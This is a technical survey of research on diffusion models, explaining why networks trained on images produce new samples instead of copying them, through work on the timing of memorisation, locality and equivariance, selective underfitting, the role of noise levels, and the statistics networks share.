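In Marion and Wu's run on 2,048 images, the quality of the samples improved, deteriorated and then improved again, a pattern called double descent. In the middle period the training loss was low, yet the generated images as a group were far from the real ones. Before the experiment, Marion and Wu had expected quality to improve until copying began and then deteriorate.

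The distance to the training images rose and fell in the same way as the distance to the test images, so the usual account of double descent cannot explain the pattern. That account comes from supervised learning, where a network learns to predict given answers, and it concerns errors on new data while the network comes to fit its training data exactly. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learns to remove heavy and light noise at different speeds, but splitting the loss by noise level showed no meaningful pattern. They point out that Bonnaire and colleagues' curve for 1,024 faces has the same shape, which that study did not discuss. Marion and Wu did not see this shape in similar experiments on ImageNet, so it may be specific to small datasets.

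### How much is explained

Marion and Wu conclude that researchers can largely explain why large models don't copy their training data. The time needed to copy grows with the dataset, and training on large datasets stops long before then. They think researchers have not explained what the network learns before that point, or why it produces good images.

The first half of this position has strong support. Different teams found the linear law in different networks, for images and for text, and it predicted the onset for a dataset eight times larger than those used to fit it. But the controlled experiments stop at 32,768 images, and Gu and colleagues' results include a case that the law does not cover. When trained on 5,000 images, their EDM networks produced noticeable numbers of copies within 4,000 passes. Since the batch size was fixed, the linear law predicts that the first copies would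 also appear within 4,000 passes for 50,000 images, but none appeared in 12,000. Limited network capacity may be the reason, or the first copies may lag further behind the onset of overfitting in larger datasets.

A lag between the separation of the losses and the first copies is well established, and Bonnaire and colleagues always saw one. In the theory of very wide networks by Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, the network starts to fit individual examples after a time proportional to their number, but it produces copies only after a time that grows faster than any power of the dimension. Actual networks copy much sooner than this, so the theory does not predict when they will start copying. It does show that the separation of the losses, which Marion and Wu use as their marker, need not coincide with copying.

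Large models also copy some images. Gu and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others that found 50 training images among 175 million generated by Stable Diffusion. They also cite work that traces such copies partly to duplicates in the training data. The effect of duplicates is compatible with the linear law. An image that occurs 100 times contributes 100/n of the loss, so the network should learn its details about 100 times sooner.

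The second half of the position is also right, because a network can avoid copying without producing anything good. In Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues' theory, the learned score degrades long before copying begins. Even at its best, the network generates only Gaussian samples, which match at most the averages and correlations of the data, so this theory alone can't explain how networks generate faces.

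An experiment by Favero and colleagues gives some idea of what real networks learn in this period. They trained two networks on sets of 2,048 CelebA faces with no image in common, then started generation from the same noise. The two networks produced nearly identical faces until they began copying, when each network's output moved towards its own training set. What they learned before then must therefore have come from the common source of the faces and the design of the networks, not from the particular images in each set.

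Two networks can agree and both be wrong, so Favero and colleagues measured errors using an artificial grammar that builds strings of eight symbols through three levels of rules. The grammar allows 262,144 of about 4.3 billion possible strings, and theory suggests that a network needs about 4,096 examples to learn all the rules. Before it began to copy, a network trained on 16,384 strings broke the rules in fewer than 15% of the strings it generated. A network trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only when it copied them from its training data.

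A deeper grammar, with five levels, takes about 10,000 examples to learn. A network trained on 1,024 learned the rules that govern neighbouring symbols but not those at the two deepest levels, so it produced off-support samples: strings that were consistent locally but wrong as a whole. Further training on the same data removed these errors only because the network began to copy its training examples.

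## What do image models learn instead of the exact optimum?

Favero and colleagues' two networks could have produced matching faces because their training images came from the same source, because of how the networks were designed, or both. Kamb and Ganguli start with the design of convolutional networks, a kind of image network that cannot represent every function. In their theory, training brings such a network close to the best function it can represent, and this function produces new images instead of copies.

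### Locality and equivariance

A layer of a convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, at every position in the image. Because the grid is small, each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels, which make up its receptive field. Stacking layers enlarges this region. Because the weights are the same everywhere, shifting the input image shifts the output by the same amount.

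These two properties are locality and translation equivariance. Let D_p(z) be the denoiser's output at pixel p for a noisy image z. The denoiser is local if D_p(z) depends only on the part of z inside a window around p. It is translation equivariant if D(Tz) = T·D(z) for every shift T. Equivariance is exact only if a pixel that leaves one side of the image re-enters on the other. Most networks instead surround the image with zeros (zero padding), so the output at a pixel near an edge can also depend on that pixel's position.

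### The best denoiser under both constraints

The squared error of a denoised image is the sum of the squared errors of its pixels, so the best output for each pixel is a separate problem. A local denoiser must give the same output at p for all noisy images that agree inside the window around p. The rest of the calculation is the one for the unrestricted optimum, with a window in place of the whole image, and the solution has the same form:

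D_p(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ,ₚ(z)·xᵢ(p), where wᵢ,ₚ(z) = exp(−dᵢ,ₚ²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ,ₚ²/2σ²)

Here xᵢ(p) is pixel p of training image xᵢ, and dᵢ,ₚ is the distance between z and xᵢ, measured only over the window around p. A training image has one weight for the whole picture in the unrestricted optimum but a separate weight at every pixel in the local optimum, so there it can have nearly all the weight in the top left corner and almost none in the bottom right.

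Equivariance requires the same function at every position, so the sum includes every patch of every training image, wherever it appears, and averages the patches' central pixels. The 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 contain about 51 million patches. Zero padding makes windows at an edge distinguishable from those in the interior, so the sum for an edge window includes only training patches at the same distance from the same edge.

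| Constraint on the denoiser | What generation ends on |
|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Equivariance | Training images, shifted by any amount |
| Locality | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of training patches from any position |

The feedback that makes the unrestricted optimum copy training images also operates here, but separately at each pixel. As the noise falls, the weights at each pixel concentrate on a single training patch. Neighbouring pixels have overlapping windows, so they tend towards compatible patches, while distant pixels can end up with patches from different training images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process settles, every pixel in the finished image has exactly the same value as the central pixel of the training patch closest to its surroundings. They call such an image a locally consistent patch mosaic.

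### A mosaic from two training images

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has a training set of one all-black and one all-white image, with windows of 3 by 3 pixels and edges that wrap around. If black is −1 and white is +1, the weighted average simplifies in the same way as for two training points on a line:

D_p(z) = tanh(S_p/σ²), where S_p is the sum of the nine noisy pixels in the window around p

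If σ = 1 and two distant windows have sums of 2 and −2, the outputs at their centres are 0.96 and −0.96, so one pixel moves towards white and the other towards black. The unrestricted optimum uses the same formula but sums over the whole image, so its output is the same at every pixel and the image turns entirely white or entirely black.

When the noise is gone, the local rule leaves every pixel black or white, matching the majority of the nine pixels in its 3×3 window, which includes the pixel itself. A straight boundary meets this condition because a white pixel beside it has six white pixels in its window. The white pixel at the tip of a square corner has only four, so corners become rounded.

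The number of valid images grows exponentially with the area of the image. A white 4×4 square without its four corner pixels satisfies the majority rule on a black background, and so do several such blobs if they are at least two pixels apart. A 32×32 image has room for 25 of them in a regular grid. Since each can be present or absent, these arrangements alone give 2²⁵ images, or more than 33 million, from two training examples. In Kamb and Ganguli's simulations, a few pixels broke the majority rule when the generation steps were too large.

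Locality limits what can influence a pixel within one step, but over many steps an influence can cross the whole image. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, calculated how fast this happens near the start of generation. For data whose statistics are the same in every direction and don't change when black and white are swapped, they simplified the local rule to an equation like the one for the spread of heat. It predicts how quickly the mutual information between two pixels grows, meaning how much knowing one pixel's value reduces uncertainty about the other's. Small trained networks matched the prediction on a grid of ±1 values and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

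### Comparison with trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on individual images by giving the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the two finished images pixel by pixel. They used two networks, a U-Net, whose receptive field can cover the whole 32×32 image, and a ResNet, a plainer stack of eight convolutional layers whose receptive field is at most 17×17 pixels. Neither had attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image directly.

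The formula requires a window size at each noise level, which the theory does not specify, so Kamb and Ganguli calibrated it to the networks. At each step of generation on a validation set, they compared the network's output with the formula's for a range of window sizes and kept the size that typically matched best. The windows were large at high noise and shrank to 3 by 3 in the last steps.

The table below shows the median r² over 100 images, where 1 is perfect agreement. All the networks use zero padding. FashionMNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

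| Dataset | Network | Local and equivariant optimum | Local optimum | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| MNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
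| CelebA | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The result for CIFAR-10 is the most impressive, because the exact optimum predicts the network's images poorly on that dataset. On FashionMNIST, even a formula that only copies training images reaches 0.80 for the U-Net, so 0.93 is less impressive. Calibration can't explain the agreement, because one window size per noise level is far too little information to specify the 3,072 numbers in a colour image, and the formula matches even odd details such as a third trouser leg.

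The networks generated these images in 150 steps, while the formula used 20. When the networks also used 20 steps, their agreement with the formula fell, for example from 0.90 to 0.82 for the U-Net on CIFAR-10. Kamb and Ganguli know of no explanation for this.

The formula without equivariance fits better only for the U-Net trained on CelebA. Eyes and mouths are in nearly the same place in every CelebA photograph, so a pixel's position is useful information. The U-Net's receptive field is large enough to include the zeros at the edges from anywhere in the image, and its faces were better structured than the ResNet's. Position also mattered for digits. ResNets trained on MNIST with edges that wrap around produced images that looked more like texture than digits, and agreement with the formula fell to 0.77.

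A U-Net with such a large receptive field could in principle represent the unrestricted optimum, yet it behaved as if its windows were small. Kamb and Ganguli conjecture that a network may use the largest window for which the optimum is simple enough for its parameters to represent. A larger window gives more ways to tell training patches apart, so the function has more separate peaks to fit. The source of a U-Net's locality remains an open question.

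### Locality from the data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes from the training images. They start from the Wiener filter, the linear denoiser with the lowest mean squared error. The filter can use any pixel to estimate any other, however far apart. It splits the image into principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns of variation in the training data, and multiplies each by λ²/(λ² + σ²), where λ² is the component's variance and σ² is the noise variance. This leaves patterns much stronger than the noise almost unchanged and nearly removes much weaker ones.

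An example with two pixels shows how this leads to locality. Suppose each pixel has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The principal components are the pixels' shared brightness, with variance 1.9, and the contrast between them, with variance 0.1. At σ = 1, the filter estimates the first pixel as 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. At σ = 0.1, these weights are 0.95 and 0.04. The filter therefore relies heavily on the neighbour at high noise and hardly at all at low noise. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero at every noise level. In ordinary photographs, pixels are highly correlated with nearby pixels and less correlated with distant ones, so the filter has a compact window that shrinks as the noise falls, like the windows that Kamb and Ganguli measured.

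To compare networks with the filter, Lukoianov and colleagues measured sensitivity fields, which show how much each input pixel affects a given output pixel. They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on CIFAR-10. The transformer's attention lets every part of the image influence every other part within one layer, but the two networks had similar sensitivity fields, and both resembled the filter's. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred faces, the fields followed correlations such as the one between the two eyes, instead of being compact. Their shape depended on the position of the output pixel.

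Lukoianov and colleagues also added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every CIFAR-10 image and trained a new U-Net on the altered images. All pixels in the W varied together, and the network's sensitivity field took on the shape of a W at the noise levels where the filter predicts it. The convolutional network had learned a dependence between distant pixels because the data contained one.

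They then built their own formula, a patch-based optimum whose windows come from the Wiener filter instead of from measurements on a network. For comparison, they refitted Kamb and Ganguli's windows to their own U-Nets. On CIFAR-10, these windows shrank from the full 32 pixels wide to 3 over ten steps of generation. The next table gives the average r² between each method's images and those of one trained U-Net, over 128 starting noises.

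| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net with a different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The Wiener filter, which uses only the average image and the correlations between pixels, beat Kamb and Ganguli's formula on these three datasets and on two others. The scores are much lower than those Kamb and Ganguli reported, but the two sets are not comparable. In this benchmark, r² falls below zero when a prediction is worse than a uniform image of the right average brightness, and the networks, noise schedules and numbers of steps also differ. Lukoianov and colleagues' formula has its own adjustable threshold, which sets how weak a dependence may be before a pixel is dropped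 from the window. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, r² varied between 0.40 and 0.77 depending on this threshold. In the bottom row, a second network predicts the first far better than any of the formulas does, especially on MNIST, which shows how much they all miss.

A good score here does not mean realistic images, either. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, show that a diffusion model with a linear denoiser can only generate samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and correlations as the training data. They trained a linear denoiser on CelebA, generated a new dataset with it, and trained a second linear denoiser on that. The two denoisers produced very similar images from the same noise, because a linear denoiser learns only the mean and correlations, which are the same for the face photographs and the blurry Gaussian images.

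The argument that locality comes from the data also doesn't explain why networks fail to copy the training images. The exact optimum uses the same data as the Wiener filter but is not local in the same way. In Lukoianov and colleagues' measurements, its sensitivity field resembles the networks' only at high noise and becomes extremely large at low noise. Pixel correlations can explain the shape of the compact windows, but only if the denoiser is restricted to linear or nearly linear functions. The Wiener filter is linear by assumption, whereas a network's restriction must come from its architecture or training, for example from the tendency to learn smooth functions first.

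### Separating the two explanations

Changing the data and the architecture one at a time can separate the two explanations. In the W experiment, the data changed and the network's behaviour changed accordingly. Levine and Weiss instead trained U-Nets with different architectures on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generated images from the same noise.

| U-Net | Generated images |
|---|---|
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
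| Three pooling layers (standard) | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Two pooling layers | Badly distorted faces |
| Standard, with fewer channels | Blurry faces |
| Standard, with edges that wrap around | Faces without a consistent position |

Pooling layers shrink the image inside the network, so adding more of them enlarges the receptive field. The pixel correlations were the same throughout, so they can't explain these differences. Locality alone can't explain them either, because the last two networks have the same receptive field as the standard one. Levine and Weiss conclude that good new images require a close match between the architecture's inductive bias and the true source of the data.

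An extra pooling level usually adds parameters, and Marion and Wu found that larger networks start to copy earlier, so some of the copying with four pooling layers in this experiment may reflect how long the networks trained. A fair comparison would follow each network from its first good samples to its first copies. Levine and Weiss's result with fully connected networks, which have no locality, is harder to dismiss. These networks copied the 1,000 faces when their narrowest layer had 1,000 units but produced new images when it had 500 or 100, so locality is evidently not necessary for novelty. Locality doesn't guarantee quality either, since polynomial denoisers restricted to patches did not produce realistic new faces.

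*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2025) reports that pre-trained diffusion models with various architectures share a local bias, which is consistent with a common cause in the data. Its explanation is that local denoising nearly minimises the training loss over much of the range of noisy images seen in training. Training would then push a network of almost any design towards local denoising, as long as the network did not reach the exact minimum.

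A stronger test would shuffle the pixels of every training image in the same random way, so that strongly correlated pixels end up far apart. If the data alone determine what a network learns, its sensitivity fields should cover the correlated pixels in their new positions, and the generated images should be as good as before once the pixels are put back in order. If convolution matters, the fields should remain more compact and the images should get worse. The W experiment is a weaker version of this test because it added one distant dependence and left all the local ones in place.

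On present evidence, the architecture limits what a model can learn, and the data determine what it learns within those limits. Kamb and Ganguli's results on CelebA fit this reading. The ResNet could use only a 17 by 17 pixel area around each pixel and produced less structured faces, while the U-Net could use the whole image and relied on position because position is useful for generating faces. Lukoianov and colleagues write that the architecture's "primary role is to capture locality patterns inherent in the data". That claim is too strong, given how much Levine and Weiss changed the images by changing only the network.

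### Networks with attention

Most modern image generators contain self-attention, a layer that combines information from all positions, weighted by how well their contents match. This violates the locality assumption. Kamb and Ganguli still compared their formula with a publicly available U-Net with self-attention, trained on CIFAR-10. They reused the window sizes from their ResNet instead of fitting new ones. The formula's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact optimum.

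The images fell into three rough groups. In some, the network's output was as incoherent as the mosaic and closely resembled it. In others, the network produced a recognisable object that looked little like the mosaic. In the largest group, the network seemed to have turned the mosaic into an object by sharpening a foreground shape and smoothing the background. The formula predicts the mosaic in these cases, but not the changes that turn it into an object.

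In *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. They obtained a closed formula only for a special case in which each patch attends to the single patch that matches it best. In this formula, each patch is pulled towards both the nearest training patch and the best-matching patch elsewhere in the same image. The second pull would make distant parts of an image agree. However, the derivation assumes that patches in an image are statistically independent, which seems to conflict with the agreement the theory is meant to explain.

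Their experiment used 2,048 images of 4 by 4 pixels, each made of four 2×2 blocks. Every image followed one of three rules for pairing four colours. Under one rule, red always appeared with green and yellow with blue. A network that processes each block separately can learn which pairs exist, but it cannot ensure that all four blocks follow the same rule. Without attention, 10.88% of the generated images were consistent, against 5.38% for randomly chosen pairs. With attention, 64.03% were consistent over a million samples. This network used learned attention weights, which the formula leaves out, so the result supports the general idea more than the formula.

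### Discrete diffusion

Bechara and colleagues derived the corresponding optimum for diffusion models on tokens. In the uniform version, which replaces tokens with random ones, the local and equivariant optimum compares the noisy window with every training patch. Each mismatched token reduces a patch's weight by the same factor as in the unrestricted case. The predicted probability of a token is the total weight of the patches with that token at their centre.

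They trained convolutional networks on 5,000 images, with windows 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, and compared the predictions for individual tokens with the formula. With eight brightness levels on CIFAR-10, the network and the formula agreed on the most likely token 92% of the time for 3×3 windows, 89% for 5×5 and 82% for 7×7. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their full probability distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical, rose from 0.02 for 3×3 windows to 0.14 for 5×5 and 1.70 for 7×7. Agreement also fell as the vocabulary grew. For 5×5 windows, it fell from about 98% with two brightness levels to 89% with eight.

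The reason is how fully the training set covers the possible patches. If each pixel takes one of K levels, a window w pixels wide has K^(w²) possible patches. Two levels and a 3×3 window give 512, and the training set supplies about 5 million patches, so it can cover every possibility many times over. Eight levels give 134 million possible patches with a 3×3 window and about 10⁴⁴ with a 7×7 window. Almost every noisy window is then unlike any training patch, and the formula depends on the few patches nearest to it. When the window is as large as the image, the formula copies training images again, but the trained network does not. Bechara and colleagues found that the gap between the formula and the network narrowed with more training images, as this explanation predicts.

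Locality and equivariance determine the learned function almost completely when the training patches cover the possible patches well. When coverage is poor, even the optimal local function changes too abruptly for the network to learn, so we must again ask what it learns instead, this time at the scale of patches.

This problem is worse in masked diffusion, where the optimum is undefined if no training patch matches every visible token. Trained networks still make sensible predictions in these cases. Bechara and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which would need infinitely large scores to reproduce an all-or-nothing match.

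Bechara and colleagues replace the exact optimum with a rule that divides a patch's weight by a fixed factor for each mismatch, and they fit that factor to the network. They tested the rule only on windows that have an exact match. On CIFAR-10 with eight levels and 5×5 windows, the KL divergence from the network's predictions was 4.20 for the exact optimum and 0.11 for the fitted rule. The exact optimum did slightly better only in the easiest case, 3×3 windows on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 with eight levels, the fitted factor was about 81 per mismatch for 3×3 windows, 12 for 5×5 and 5 for 7×7, so each mismatch reduced a patch's weight less when the windows were larger. The theory does not predict these values, and Bechara and colleagues suppose that they depend on the architecture and the training.

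## Does the learned model miss its objective everywhere, or only where it was never trained?

Locality and equivariance describe how a network's function differs from the exact optimum, but not on which inputs it differs. The exact optimum is defined for every possible noisy image, but a network is trained only on noisy versions of its training images. In *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that large networks match the exact optimum closely on the inputs used in training and depart from it on the inputs that arise during generation. They call this selective underfitting.

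### Thin shells around the training images

Song and colleagues worked mainly with SiT models, a family of diffusion transformers, trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. A separate network compresses each image to 4,096 numbers, and the SiT works on those instead of pixels. A noisy input is (1−t)·x + t·ε, where x is the compressed image, ε is random noise, and t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise).

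More than 99% of random noise vectors with 4,096 entries have lengths between 62 and 66, close to √4096 = 64. At t = 0.5, nearly all noisy versions of an image x therefore lie between 31 and 33 units from the point 0.5·x, in a thin spherical shell. The trained region consists of one such shell for each training image. Training almost never produces an input only 20 units from the centre of a shell, so an error there adds almost nothing to the loss.

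Song and colleagues found that the shells hardly overlap when t is below 0.8. An input inside a shell almost certainly came from the image at the shell's centre, so the exact denoiser returns that image.

Generation starts at t = 1, where all the shells coincide. To see whether samples stay in the trained region, Song and colleagues divided each sample's distance from the centre of the best-matching shell by that shell's radius. This ratio stays close to 1 for training inputs, but for images generated by the largest SiT it rose above 1 soon after the start. Any path to a new image must eventually leave the shells, because noisy versions of a new image lie outside them at low noise. The measurement shows how early samples leave the shells but doesn't identify the cause.

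### Inside and outside the shells

Song and colleagues then compared the learned score with the empirical score for SiT models of four sizes. Larger models were closer to the empirical score inside the shells but further from it along the paths they followed during generation.

They also added noise to 200 training images and had the largest model denoise them. For t below 0.8, the model consistently recovered the original image.

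These two experiments are weaker evidence than they appear. Inside a shell, the exact denoiser's output is the clean image, so any improvement in denoising brings a network closer to the empirical score there, even if the network is approaching the population optimum. Any good denoiser also returns a lightly noised image to roughly its original, even if it was not trained on that image. The return from t just below 0.8, where the noise has nearly four times the weight of the image, is harder to explain without some memorization of the training images. Noisy versions of held-out images would have been a useful control in both experiments.

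Song and colleagues ran a small test with such a control. They trained a network on 100 points from a 20-dimensional Gaussian, whose true score they knew. Inside the shells, the learned score converged to the empirical score and stopped approaching the true one, but it did approach the true score over the whole distribution.

Classifier-free guidance provides further evidence. In this common technique, one network learns to denoise both with and without a class label, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two outputs to produce better images. The two exact optima are nearly identical inside the shells at most noise levels, because both return the image at the centre. But the learned outputs differ clearly during generation, so the useful difference must arise largely outside the shells.

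### Widening the trained region

In their most informative experiment, Song and colleagues varied the inputs a network was trained on but kept the function it was trained to match the same. That function was always the exact denoiser for the same 100,000 ImageNet images. The training inputs were noisy versions of those images alone or of a larger set containing them, up to all of ImageNet.

With the smallest set of inputs, as in ordinary training, the networks generated new images, but with much larger sets they generated copies of the 100,000 images. The result was the same for a SiT and a U-Net.

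The extra inputs directly train the networks to copy, since the target for a noisy version of any other image is a blend of the 100,000, and at low noise it is usually just one of them. The change is therefore unsurprising, but it counts against lack of capacity as the reason ordinary training doesn't produce copies, since these networks evidently had enough capacity to copy from a set of 100,000 images. They didn't learn to do so in ordinary training because it rarely included inputs where copying and generalising require different outputs.

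A model can thus come close to the minimum of its loss and still produce new images, because much of the difference between the learned function and the exact optimum occurs where it barely affects the loss. Failure to meet the training objective is too simple an explanation for novelty.

### How close to the minimum

However, a network cannot match the empirical score arbitrarily closely inside the shells if its samples are to leave them. Generation starts inside the overlapping shells, and a perfect match throughout them, at every noise level, would keep the sample inside until it reached a training image.

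*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. It compares the learned score with the empirical score on noisy training images, and with the true score on noisy images from the source. Both distances can be very small only if the number of training images grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. A small distance from the empirical score makes the generated distribution close to the training set, and a small distance from the true score makes it close to the source, so both can be small only if the training set itself closely approximates the source.

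The theorem applies to any architecture. It conflicts with Song and colleagues' comparison to benign overfitting, in which a network fits its training data perfectly and still predicts new data well, though they call the comparison structural instead of literal. The two studies are compatible if large diffusion models match the empirical score closely but not perfectly. The theorem's threshold applies to an error summed over all dimensions and noise levels, so a network can exceed it while being nearly right at each input.

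Farghly and colleagues average over all possible noise, while *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies training with a fixed number of noise draws per image. Overfitting is harmless with a single draw and becomes more harmful as the number grows. Ordinary training draws fresh noise every time it uses an image, so it is much closer to the case with many draws, where overfitting is harmful.

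### The middle noise levels

The errors that lead to new images matter more at some noise levels than at others. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduced Gu and colleagues' result with two EDM networks. The network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images mostly copied its training images, while the one trained on 50,000 did not. They then generated images with one network but switched to the other for part of the noise range.

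| Noise levels handled by the other network | Copies, mainly the 1,000-image network | Copies, mainly the 50,000-image network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0% |
| High (σ above 8.4) | 93.0% | 0% |
| Middle (σ from 0.14 to 8.4) | 0% | 92.2% |
| Low (σ below 0.14) | 91.0% | 0% |

Dodson and colleagues explain this with two quantities, the largest weight that the exact denoiser gives to any single training image and coverage, which is the share of noisy new images that fall inside the shell of some training image. At high noise, coverage is almost complete, but the exact output is a blend of many images, so learning it does no harm. At low noise, the exact output is a single training image, but the shells cover almost none of the noisy new images. Dodson and colleagues prove that once the shells are separate, infinitely many functions minimise the loss on the shells. At some intermediate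 noise levels, both quantities are high, and a network can learn to turn noisy new images into training images.

Even the network that copied was far from the exact optimum at low noise. Given test images with very little noise added, it almost never returned a training image, whereas the exact denoiser nearly always does. This weakens the argument that large learning rates prevent copying, because that argument applies most strongly at the lowest noise levels, which hardly affected copying here.

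Dodson and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 photographs of cars. When they left the noise levels from σ = 1 to σ = 5 out of the training objective, the share of samples that were copies of training images fell from 78.8% to 0.7%. Image quality, measured by FID, also improved, from 3.72 to 2.35.

### Networks trained on separate images

Favero and colleagues' networks, trained on different images, behaved similarly even on inputs that the loss barely constrains, at least until they began to copy. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, had already found such agreement when they trained pairs of U-Nets on separate sets of CelebA faces and generated images from the same noise. Whether the two networks agreed depended on the size of the training sets.

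| Faces in each set | Generated images |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of training images, different for each network |
| 1,000 | Similar to a training image, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical for both networks, and unlike the training images |

When the network was trained on 100,000 faces, its denoising error was essentially the same on training images as on new images at every noise level. The exact optimum has almost no error on training images once the shells are separate, so this network missed its objective inside the shells too, and selective underfitting does not describe its behavior. The U-Net had only 7.6 million parameters, and a larger or longer-trained network might behave differently.

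Kadkhodaie and colleagues gave both networks the same starting noise and also the same fresh noise, which their sampler adds at each step. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, varied the two kinds of noise separately with the same trained networks. Agreement, measured by cosine similarity (1 for images identical up to brightness), averaged 0.91 when the noise added at each step was the same and 0.02 when it was different. Changing only the starting noise lowered it from 0.93 to 0.89.

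Emmerling and colleagues also replaced one fifth of the added noise at a time. Replacing the first or last fifth changed the final image less than replacing a fifth in the middle, when the broad layout exists but the identity of the face is not yet determined. In another test, the outputs of two networks, each trained for 50 passes on only 500 butterfly pictures, also agreed. Agreement therefore does not require a large training set if training is short.

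The agreement also weakens at low noise. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports that two U-Nets trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces produced different results when denoising the same lightly noised inputs.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues distinguish a model's variance, which is how much it depends on the particular training images, from its bias, which is how far it remains from the truth with any amount of data. Agreement between models trained on different images shows only that their variance is low.

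### Harmonic bases

To find out what their networks had in common, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the denoiser's Jacobian, a matrix that records how each output pixel responds to a small change in each input pixel. Because their networks had no additive constants, multiplying the noisy image by this matrix gives the denoised image. Splitting the matrix into its eigenvectors eₖ gives

D(z) = Σₖ sₖ(z)·⟨z, eₖ(z)⟩·eₖ(z)

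Here ⟨z, eₖ⟩ is the amount of the pattern eₖ in the noisy image, and sₖ is the share of it that the network keeps. The Wiener filter has the same form but uses the same patterns for every image, while the network's patterns depend on the image it is denoising. The network's patterns look like waves that run along the contours of the face and fill its smooth areas, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

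They proposed that the networks are biased towards such patterns, whatever the training data, and tested this on artificial images. Such patterns are known to be close to optimal for images with smooth areas separated by smooth contours. On these images, the networks' errors fell at almost the best possible rate as the noise decreased.

Pictures of a single disk are harder for the networks. Five numbers determine each picture: two for the disk's position, one for its size and two for the brightness of the disk and background. At low noise, the best possible denoiser keeps only the five patterns that correspond to changes in these numbers. The trained network kept those five as well as wave patterns along the edge of the disk and in the background, so it failed to remove some of the noise. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise fell.

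Kadkhodaie and colleagues also ran a version of the pixel-shuffling test, which can separate the effects of data and architecture. Their network did substantially worse on shuffled faces than on the originals. A Wiener filter would do equally well on both, so the network's design must matter.

Harmonic bases are not a general explanation, though. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) did not find them in diffusion transformers. Transformers generalised better when their attention was more local, and restricting attention to small windows improved generalisation and image quality when training data were scarce.

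### Shared averages and correlations

U-Nets and transformers nevertheless generate similar images from the same noise. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) trained a network of each kind on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces, then generated images from the same starting noise with a sampler that adds no further noise. All four networks produced similar faces, and so did the Wiener filter. The filter relies on the average image and pixel correlations, which are almost the same for any two large random samples of faces.

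Random matrix theory describes how correlations estimated from n images differ from the true ones. The ideal Wiener filter, as before, multiplies the k-th principal component by λₖ²/(λₖ² + σ²), where λₖ² is the component's true variance. On average over possible training sets, a linear denoiser learned from n images behaves as if the noise variance were not σ² but a larger number κ, which satisfies

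κ = σ² + (κ/n)·Σₖ λₖ²/(λₖ² + κ)

For example, suppose every component has variance 1 and σ² = 0.1. With as many training images as dimensions, κ is 0.37, and the denoiser multiplies each component by 0.73 instead of the ideal 0.91. With ten times as many images, κ is 0.11 and the factor is 0.90. A denoiser trained on too little data therefore pulls images towards the average more than it should, most strongly in the components with little variance, which contain the fine detail.

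The theory also predicts that, at each noise level, two linear denoisers will disagree most in components whose variance is about κ. As the noise falls, the greatest disagreement therefore moves from the overall shape of a face to its fine detail. Fine detail also needs more training images before it becomes consistent, which may be why separately trained networks diverge at low noise.

Wang and colleagues checked these predictions on networks trained on 300 to 30,000 images. Networks trained on up to 1,000 images mostly copied them. With 3,000 or more, the generated faces were no closer to the network's own training set than to the other training set. At 3,000, the faces were too smooth and resembled an average face, as the theory predicts. This effect had disappeared by about 30,000.

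In another experiment, the researchers divided the images so that the two sets had different averages or variances. The networks then agreed much less, which is good evidence that shared statistics contribute to the agreement.

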